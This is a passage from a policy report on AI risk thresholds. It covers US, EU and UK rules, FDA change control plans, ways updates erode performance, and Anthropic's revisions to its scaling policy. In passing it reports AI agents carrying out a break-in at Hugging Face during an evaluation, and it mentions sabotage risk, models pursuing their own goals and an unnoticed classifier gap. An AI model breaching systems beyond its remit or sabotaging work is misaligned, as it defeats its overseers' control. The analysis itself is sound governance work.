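*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company required to have a framework. Singer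 and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with a published framework as the main requirement. New York is stricter than California on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and on repeat violations, which carry a maximum penalty of $3 million. The state is also setting up an oversight office within its financial regulator. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

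### Voluntary standards and guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends that organisations determine and document their risk tolerance, decide whether a project should proceed, and plan how they will monitor the system after release. NIST chose not to prescribe a tolerance, and nobody inspects organisations that use the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision, mainly to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes would not affect the advice on thresholds.

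ISO and its partner body, the IEC, published two relevant standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 offers only guidance on applying the general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. It requires organisations to establish criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. An auditor could check that the hospital group had set a limit for missed sepsis cases and had a process for applying it, but the certificate would not show that 15% was the right limit.

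These standards can gain some legal force indirectly. SB 53, for example, requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a company that claims to follow NIST's advice but doesn't could face a penalty for a misleading statement.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026), written mainly for its own departments, advises teams to compare each risk with a measurable "risk appetite" before planning how to reduce it. Ideally, the department's board has approved this appetite. Board approval separates the people who choose the limit from those who run the project, although both belong to the same department. The toolkit calls defining the appetite the hardest part of the process.

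The toolkit's scoring method works poorly for rare disasters. Teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The lowest likelihood rating covers everything below 5%, so a catastrophe with a 4% chance gets the same score as one with a one-in-a-million chance. Both score 5, as does a negligible problem that is almost certain to occur. A department that used AI for anything potentially lethal would need a separate limit for severe harms.

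| Rule | What the organisation must or should write beforehand | Who may check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Metrics and thresholds for testing | National authorities, and outside assessors for some products | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | A monitoring plan | National authorities | Start date unclear |
| EU code | Tiers, acceptance criteria, trigger points and forecasts | The AI Office | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are in force |
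| SB 53 | A framework that includes its approach to thresholds | California's attorney general, and anyone who reads it | In force |
| RAISE Act | A similar framework | New York's attorney general and the new office | Applies from January 2027 |
| NIST framework | A risk tolerance | Nobody outside the organisation | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Criteria for acceptable risk | Auditors, if the organisation seeks a certificate | Voluntary |
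| UK toolkit | A measurable risk appetite | The department's board | Guidance |

### Whether developers should set their own limits

Developers can examine models that nobody outside the company has seen, and their test methods change faster than legislation can. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 tries to ease it by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later.

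Developers profit from releasing models, and a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. Suppose two companies in California each release a model that solves 65% of the Cybench hacking exercises, without extra safeguards. One had promised extra safeguards for any model above 60%. The other had promised "appropriate measures" for models that give attackers "meaningful" help. Only the first company has clearly broken its framework, so the company that made the more specific promise faces the greater legal risk. The EU code reduces this problem by requiring measurable tiers, but a company can still set a tier so high that its models are unlikely to reach it.

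A government could avoid the problem by setting the same limit for everyone, but that has drawbacks too. A miss rate that is tolerable where nurses provide a second check may be far too high for a system that works alone. If the law named a particular test, companies would train their models to do well on it, and they would all overlook any dangers the test didn't measure. The limit could also go out of date quickly. Claude models' scores on Cybench more than doubled in seven months of 2025, less time than many laws take to pass.

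Another objection to numerical limits is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already places too heavy a burden on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments delayed this problem without correcting it. On her view, numerical limits would add to that burden. A legislator who shared her concern could still favour replacing some of the paperwork with numerical limits, since a provider may find a clear limit cheaper to meet than a long list of procedures.

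Most of these objections apply more strongly to requiring the same test of every company than to setting the same limit on harm. A law could set that limit for a given use and let each company choose how to show that its system stays within it. This could work for sepsis models now, because hospitals can count missed cases. It would be much harder for frontier models, because nobody can yet reliably link their test scores to the probability of a catastrophe.

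For frontier models, letting an authority reject a company's reasons for its own threshold would probably help more at present. The AI Office comes closest to this, because it can read those reasons in full and test the model. California's authorities can penalise a company that ignores its own framework, but SB 53 gives them no power to reject a threshold for being too high.

### Proposals for government testing and legal limits

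Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release and that the law make these tests mandatory. Governments would set the safety standards, drawing on methods that companies already use, and would keep authority over important decisions. This goes further than OpenAI's proposal earlier that year, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

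Microsoft also wants limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. These would tighten as the systems became more capable and worked with less human direction. The company calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities altogether, but does not commit to a ban.

Microsoft proposes that legislators create powers in advance to deal with dangers that nobody has yet identified. As with alert levels, officials could first demand more information, testing or safeguards, and later restrict access to computing power if the danger grew.

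The proposal would move some decisions away from companies with a financial interest in them, but Microsoft has interests of its own. It develops AI models and sells computing power to other developers, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one. Governments would also need testers as skilled as those at the companies, or they would have to rely on the companies' own results.

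A government test before release would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during one of the company's own evaluations. Microsoft's limits on autonomous research would apply earlier, but officials could not enforce them without seeing what a company's models do internally.

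## How criteria stay consistent when the system or the test changes

A written limit keeps its meaning only if people can tell a change in the system from a change in the test or in the criterion itself. Suppose the sepsis model missed 12% of cases last year and misses 9% this year. The model may have improved, the engineers may have tested it on records from younger patients, or someone may have decided that a flag raised six hours late no longer counts as a miss.

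The easiest way to keep criteria consistent is to change one thing at a time. If the hospital group wants to retrain its model and replace its test records, it can first run the old model on both the old and new records. The group can then see how much the new records alone change the results before it tests the new model.

### Which changes to the system reopen the assessment

The group can list the changes that call for a new assessment before the first release, when nobody has an update waiting.

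| Change | What the group does before using the changed system |
|---|---|
| A new screen layout | Checks that the model gives the same scores as before on stored records, and that nurses still notice the flags |
| Retraining on newer records | Repeats the full test on records the model has never seen |
| A new input, such as nurses' notes | Repeats the full test, including cases where the notes are missing |
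| Use in another hospital | Tests the unchanged model on that hospital's records |
| A new tool that lets the model order antibiotics | Starts again from the choice of limit, because the 15% assumed that a nurse would examine each flagged patient |

A model needs a separate test at each new hospital because it can behave very differently at each one, as Wong and colleagues found when they compared four health systems.

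No list will cover every change, so the group also needs a default. The safest is to run the full test for any change not on the list. Engineers who want a shorter test then have to justify it, and they can add that kind of change to the list for next time.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives examples of changes that should reopen an assessment, including further post-training, access to more tools, more computation at the time of use, and new ways of building the model into other products. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the changed model. However, the change must be "material", and the company is the first to judge whether it is. The company could remove much of the doubt by listing in advance which changes always count as material.

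### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA again. This process works better for a hip implant than for software that could improve with each month's data. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make changes that the FDA has reviewed in advance.

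The FDA published guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer writes | What the sepsis project might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | A limited number of specific changes, and how often it expects to make them | Retrain once a year on new records from the same wards, with the same inputs |
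| Modification Protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the criteria for passing | The new version may miss at most 21 of 200 new sepsis cases |
| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together | Retraining may improve detection overall but worsen it for older patients |

In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not implement the update. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

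As an exception, a manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if someone loaded the wrong file, but the manufacturer could abuse the exception, because each retest gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of retests and require new data for each one.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover retraining the sepsis model, but almost certainly couldn't allow it to prescribe. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those updates.

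Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers also had to show that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

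### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the rules, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation.

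The idea resembles the FDA's, but the EU provides much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes. A provider could describe its plan as "periodic retraining to improve performance" and argue that this covers almost any change. The Act's concept of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device law, which a sepsis model may also have to satisfy.

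After unplanned retraining, a provider has to test the model to find out whether it needs a new assessment, because the effect of retraining on compliance depends partly on how the retrained model performs. A provider that sells in both the US and the EU could avoid much of this uncertainty by including an FDA-style plan, with its numerical criteria, in its EU documentation.

### How small losses add up

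A system's performance can decline even when every update is tested, if each test compares the new version only with the previous one. Suppose the hospital group accepts any update that lowers the sepsis detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. The original model detects 90% of cases, and the 15% limit on missed cases requires a model to detect at least 85%.

| Version | Cases detected | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the fixed limit |
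|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | Passes |
| Update 1 | 88% | Passes | Passes |
| Update 2 | 86% | Passes | Passes |
| Update 3 | 84% | Passes | Fails |
| Update 4 | 82% | Passes | Fails |
| Update 5 | 80% | Passes | Fails |

After five approved updates, the model misses twice as many patients as the original, even though each update met the same rule. The third update would have failed if it had been judged against the fixed limit.

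Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". Some trials test whether a new drug, which may be cheaper or easier to take, is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, the drugs can become steadily less effective.

The table assumes that the group knows each version's true detection rate, but a 2-point difference is hard to measure in practice. Suppose an update is exactly as good as the old version, and the two disagree on 6% of sepsis cases. The group would need about 930 cases to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the update is no more than 2 points worse. At 200 cases a year, that would take more than four and a half years. If the group instead approved every update that was not clearly worse, it could easily accept losses larger than 2 points.

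A fixed limit with a margin for chance protects better. Under the rule of at most 21 misses in 200 cases, an update with a true miss rate of 12% would pass only about 30% of the time, so the rule would probably stop the decline at the first update.

### What Feng, Emerson and Simon found

How much a system's performance declines over successive updates depends on which earlier versions each update is compared with. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several approval policies 50 times each. The simulated software classified patients as having a disease or not. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than 5 points below the comparison version's, and at least one of them was higher.

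In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each proposal looked like a fair trade, but every two updates left the software worse on both measures. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version:

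| Policy | Steady decline, starting at 79% | Improvement, then ups and downs, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the original | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 78% | 80% |
| Never update | 79% | 70% |

Comparing only with the last version led to about nine updates in the first simulation and a loss of about 7 points on both measures. Comparing only with the original prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, where the original was so weak that the software could improve a great deal and then lose much of the improvement while still passing. Comparing each update with both versions, as the FDA advises, guards against both problems, though a slow decline from a peak several versions back could still pass.

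The policy that did well in both simulations required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15-round window. Each new set of tests used up part of this allowance, and the manufacturer got that part back once the tests fell outside the window. The limit addresses the problem that even a strict test will eventually pass a bad update if the manufacturer proposes enough of them.

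The strict policy delayed some good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, sensitivity averaged 75% over the whole period under the strict policy, 77% when updates had to match only the last version, and 79% when every update was approved. Sensitivity ended at about 80% under all three policies. For a system that serves many patients, such a delay could matter as much as an occasional bad update.

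Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients stayed much the same. In a further simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average but better at certain times. The strict policy approved some of them, and sensitivity averaged 69%, compared with 71% for a system that nobody updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies how to limit such errors when the data shift over time. Feng and colleagues also doubted that automatic approval could run indefinitely without either letting in bad updates or blocking too many good ones. They suggested that experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

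A decline can also spread from one product to the next. Many US devices reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. The comparison stays fixed until the FDA clears the changed version in a later application, after which manufacturers can use that version instead.

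### A fixed floor and a fixed reference

Later work has combined a minimum standard with a comparison against a reference version. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *AEGIS*, using a sepsis model built from public intensive-care records. They rejected any update that detected less than 65% of cases. An update went to clinicians for review if it detected less than 66%, or fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model's 72.3%.

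Over ten updates, the floor alone rejected only a version trained on badly corrupted data, which detected 43%. The comparison with the original also caught an update that detected 70.2%. That is well above the floor, but a series of such updates could have brought the model most of the way down to it. The researchers created the data problems on purpose, so the results confirm that the rules work as designed but don't show how often such declines happen in hospitals.

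In the same experiment, one update was approved even though it wrongly flagged 14% of patients without sepsis, up from 7% with the original. It detected 82% of cases, more than the original, and detection was the only measure on which the two were compared. The separate limit on false flags was very lenient. Updates therefore have to be compared with the reference version on every measure that matters, or a developer can improve one measure by sacrificing another.

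Afdideh and colleagues also tried a rule with no tolerance on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. Each update had to score at least as well as the last released version. This rule prevents a gradual decline, but if a version scores well partly by luck, later versions that are just as good will often fail. The last five updates all failed this way, although each was above the safety floor. It is usually better to compare updates with a fixed reference and allow a small tolerance.

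The *AEGIS* system judges the new version and the released version separately, because rejecting an update does not protect patients if the version already in use is failing. When the corrupted data arrived, it rejected the update and raised an alarm about the released version. The hospital would then have no version it could trust and would have to go back to screening without the model.

### Replacing a test

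A test can stop being useful even if the system stays the same. Models may come to solve nearly all of its tasks, or its questions and answers may leak into training data, so that a high score reflects memory more than ability. Under the EU code, a company must reopen its assessment of a model if new developments seriously weaken the tests that assessment relied on, even if the model has not changed.

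A developer that replaces a test has to find the score on the new test that corresponds to the old threshold. Examination boards do something similar to keep grades comparable from year to year. Suppose the threshold for a dangerous capability is 60% on a set of hacking exercises, and the developer switches to a harder set. A model that scores 60% on the old set might score only 25% on the new one, so keeping the threshold at 60% would permit models far more dangerous than the old test did.

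The developer starts by running both tests on the same versions of its models, with the same tools, time and number of attempts. Here are invented results for six versions:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| New test | 6% | 9% | 17% | 19% | 28% | 29% |

A straight line fitted to these results maps a score of 60% on the old test to about 25% on the new one. Version E scored 60% on the old test and 28% on the new one, so a developer relying on that version alone would have set the new threshold 3 points higher.

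The developer then has to state the error, because some versions are relatively better at one test than the other and the points do not lie exactly on the line. A model at the old threshold has a 90% range of about 21% to 30% on the new test. Since the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, the developer should use the lower end, 21%. That corresponds to about 50% on the old test, so the standard becomes about 10 points stricter on that test. If the developer finds this too strict and chooses 25% instead, the new threshold would let through roughly half of the models that the old one would only just have caught.

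More versions narrow the range, but only to a point. With 20 versions and the same scatter, the lower end would rise only to about 22%, because the two tests measure slightly different abilities. With three versions, the range would be about three times as wide. Developers should therefore keep old versions of their models and introduce a new test before every recent model scores close to 100% on the old one, since the old test can't be used to compare models after that.

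If questions from the old test have leaked, a model that has memorised some of them scores too high on that test, so a given old score seems to correspond to a lower score on the new test. The new threshold is then set too low, which makes it too strict for a dangerous capability and too lenient for a test that a model has to do well on, such as one for detecting sepsis. The developer should compare the tests using only versions of the model trained before the leak.

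Sometimes the developer should not convert the threshold. The hospital group's 15% limit applies to patients, and the test records are only used to estimate how many the model misses. Suppose the group replaces old records with new ones that better represent its current patients, and the reference version's miss rate rises from 10% to 13%. Raising the limit to 18% to match would mean accepting more missed patients. The group should keep the limit at 15% and acknowledge that the model is closer to it than the group thought. Converting a threshold makes sense only when the score stands in for something the test does not measure directly.

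A developer can also define a threshold by reference to a model instead of a score. METR's template for developers does this for biological and chemical weapons. METR notes that the makers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because those models might have reached such a threshold. It then presumes that any model with similar test results has reached the threshold, unless later evidence suggests otherwise. This kind of threshold can stay the same when the test changes, because testers can run the new test on the reference models. But it works only while they have access to those models, ideally in versions that do not refuse dangerous questions.

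### Rules for revising a criterion

People sometimes have good reasons to change the criterion itself, but they may also come up with reasons just after a system fails to meet it. The following rules make it harder to change a criterion in response to a failure, but each could also keep a mistaken limit in place.

The sepsis group already requires a written reason that does not depend on the model's score. The group can still learn from results, since a failed test often draws attention to a bad criterion. Suppose the sepsis model fails, and the engineers discover that many of the "missed" patients already had a diagnosis when they arrived. The result prompted the discovery, but the reason for leaving those patients out does not depend on it. To check, the group can also apply the new definition to every earlier version of the model. If the failed version's score improves much more than the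 others, someone should look into why.

A version history records each criterion, its dates and the reason for each change, and people can still correct mistakes. The FDA asks for a version number on each change control plan and, where practicable, a copy that marks the changes. The EU code requires a changelog.

Someone outside the project team, such as the senior doctor in the sepsis project, should approve the change. Changing a plan the FDA has authorised generally requires a new authorisation, so the approver is outside the company. But an outsider may be slow or may not understand the problem, and a manufacturer may keep a poor plan to avoid another application. A deadline for the decision, with written reasons for any refusal, would limit the delay. The outsider also needs to review only what has changed, and the FDA says it will focus its own review on the changes.

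Loosening a limit should require stronger evidence than tightening it. This is the rule most likely to preserve a mistake, because a limit can be too strict as well as too loose. If nurses miss 30% of 200 sepsis cases a year and the model would miss 16%, a limit that keeps the model off the wards could mean 28 more missed cases each year. The rule is still justified where the people who want a looser limit also gain from it, since they will look harder for evidence on their side. But the group must be able to obtain the stronger evidence, for example by having someone outside the project measure the nurses' miss rate. While gathering that evidence, the group could also allow a trial on one ward with extra nursing rounds.

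It isn't always clear whether a change makes the criteria stricter or looser. If the limit on missed cases drops from 15% to 10%, the engineers may meet it by making the model flag many more healthy patients. A change that tightens one limit but is likely to worsen another measure should face the higher burden.

Nobody should loosen a criterion while a result is pending. If the group finds a mistake halfway through a test, it should finish the test, report the result under the old criterion, and apply the new one to fresh records. At 200 cases a year, gathering those records could delay the hospital by a year, unless it has set some aside for a second test. An exception for plain errors, such as a mislabelled file, would be reasonable if the person who approves the correction has not seen the scores.

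A frontier developer tests its models so often that it may always have some result pending. Taken literally, a rule against loosening thresholds while results are pending would then prevent it from ever correcting a threshold that was too strict. The developer could instead review its thresholds on fixed dates and apply any looser threshold only to models it has not started testing.

### Carrying an assessment over to a similar model

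Developers release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones, and a full assessment of each would take time that testers could spend on more dangerous models. The EU code therefore lets a company rely partly on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company must show this separately for each risk.

To serve as a reference, a model must have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. The company must also know the model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

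- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant light benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A company that meets the criteria for a risk does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

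The condition on benchmarks needs an allowance for error. If a new model were exactly as capable as the reference, it would score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance. With ten independent benchmarks, it would score higher on at least one about 999 times in 1,000. But the allowance can hide real gains if the benchmarks have few tasks. Chance alone can easily produce a 10-point difference between two runs of a 40-task test. The code requires a wide safety margin for such uncertainty, and larger tests would make that margin easier to meet.

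A reference model must normally complete the full assessment itself, so a company can't easily build a series of models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last without thoroughly testing any of them. However, the code also accepts models released before its publication in July 2025 as references, whether or not they had a comparable assessment. If a company relies on one that didn't, neither the new model nor its reference may have been thoroughly assessed.

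If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time for a model already in use, particularly if the new evidence concerns a danger both models share. A company could adopt a stricter rule and treat the loss of the reference as a reason to restrict the newer model at once.

The code exempts a company from its security requirements for any model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more capable models without anyone revising the code. This makes sense if thieves would gain nothing they could not already get, but it makes the level of danger at which security becomes mandatory depend on what other developers release.

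## What happened when companies' models reached their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all built models that reached a threshold the company had set in advance, or came so close that the company could not rule out that they had. In the best-known cases, the company added safeguards in response. But companies also rewrote their frameworks, sometimes shortly before the old wording would have applied. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company publishes a list of its changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records eight revisions since the first policy of September 2023.

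### Anthropic's first revisions

The 2023 policy required level 3 safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication, which means copying itself to other computers and running there without human help. In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at that threshold called for level 3 safeguards. No Anthropic model had met the old threshold, so the change didn't release the company from a duty it already had.

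Version 2.0 also dropped the tests specified in advance. Instead, Anthropic had to make a case that each model was far enough from every threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A written case can use more evidence than a fixed test, but the people who write it already know the test results.

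Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, the distance in effective compute that tests were supposed to establish between current models and a threshold. It concluded that the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. That assessment is fair, but uncertainty about how fast a model will improve is a reason for a wider margin, and in version 2.0 Anthropic asked only for informal estimates.

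When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed where it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

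The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the buffer, so two of these shortfalls would not have broken the new rules. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. That is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

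In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It had made that promise to deal with limits that nobody could yet write, but it found that dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released its first model with level 3 safeguards.

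### The level 3 safeguards

That model was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on who could be exempted from the classifiers, rewards for finding ways past them, and stronger security for the model's weights.

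In this case, an if-then commitment worked much as its designers intended. The company had identified the danger and prepared the safeguards beforehand, and it acted while the danger was still unproven.

But Anthropic had made the security requirement easier to meet eight days earlier. Version 2.2, dated 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 had to stop. Until then, the only insiders excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. Those reasons may be sound, and they don't depend on how Opus 4 scored, but Anthropic could have given them months earlier, when no model was waiting for release.

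Safeguards that are ready at release may also not keep working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for security, describes how the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". During those months, the relevant key control indicator was whether the classifiers were running as described, and nobody was monitoring it closely enough.

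### The end of the commitment to pause

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the safeguards for the threshold it had passed were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment as one to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level.

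Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. For AI that automates research, for example, the policy recommends that developers secure their weights to roughly RAND's level 4, one step above the level designed to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes ambitious research on security but no promise to reach level 4.

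Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This applies the argument about marginal risk to pausing. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up an unconditional commitment.

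Anthropic still commits to some delays, depending on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
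| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race against careless competitors, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a much weaker commitment than the old rule.

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grade itself against them. If the company goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Outsiders now learn more than before, but the new policy mostly requires Anthropic to explain why it went ahead, whereas the old one stated in advance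 what would stop a release.

### The automated-research threshold

The first test of this new approach was the threshold for AI that does AI research. Such systems could bring every other danger on the company's list sooner, because each generation of them could help build a better one.

Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds in this area: the ability to fully automate entry-level research and, above that, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It said this was becoming harder to rule out and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6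 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. The current text has no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic removed this lower limit just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below it, although it says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Much of the analysis survived, because the company's regular risk reports now cover sabotage.

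A company can meet the remaining threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

- The company observes or expects AI's overall abilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. It must use two baselines, the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
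- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year brings two years of progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. In general, progress at r times the normal rate gives a gain of 9<sup>r</sup> in a year.

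Anthropic has reworded this definition twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the phrase meant doubling the rate of progress. That is harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to run on the same number of chips.

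In July, Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that the threshold isn't reached if AI helps a great deal but something else slows progress enough that it doesn't speed up. The rates in the table are invented, and 1 is the fastest sustained progress ever seen without AI's help.

| What is happening | Rate expected without AI | Actual rate | Does the rate meet the current definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
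| Researchers are twice as productive, but chips are scarce | 1 | 1.4 | No |
| AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Most of the speed-up comes from extra compute | 1.8 | 2 | No |
| AI doubles an otherwise steady rate | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Anthropic excluded the second row on the grounds that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives little sign of that. This reasoning is coherent, but both rewordings resolved an ambiguity in favour of the reading under which the threshold takes longer to reach. The July version took effect only a week before the date by which outside reviewers later thought the threshold might already have been crossed. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the change in a section on the updated threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August.

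### What METR found in 2026

In May 2026, METR, the evaluator whose early work inspired if-then commitments, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

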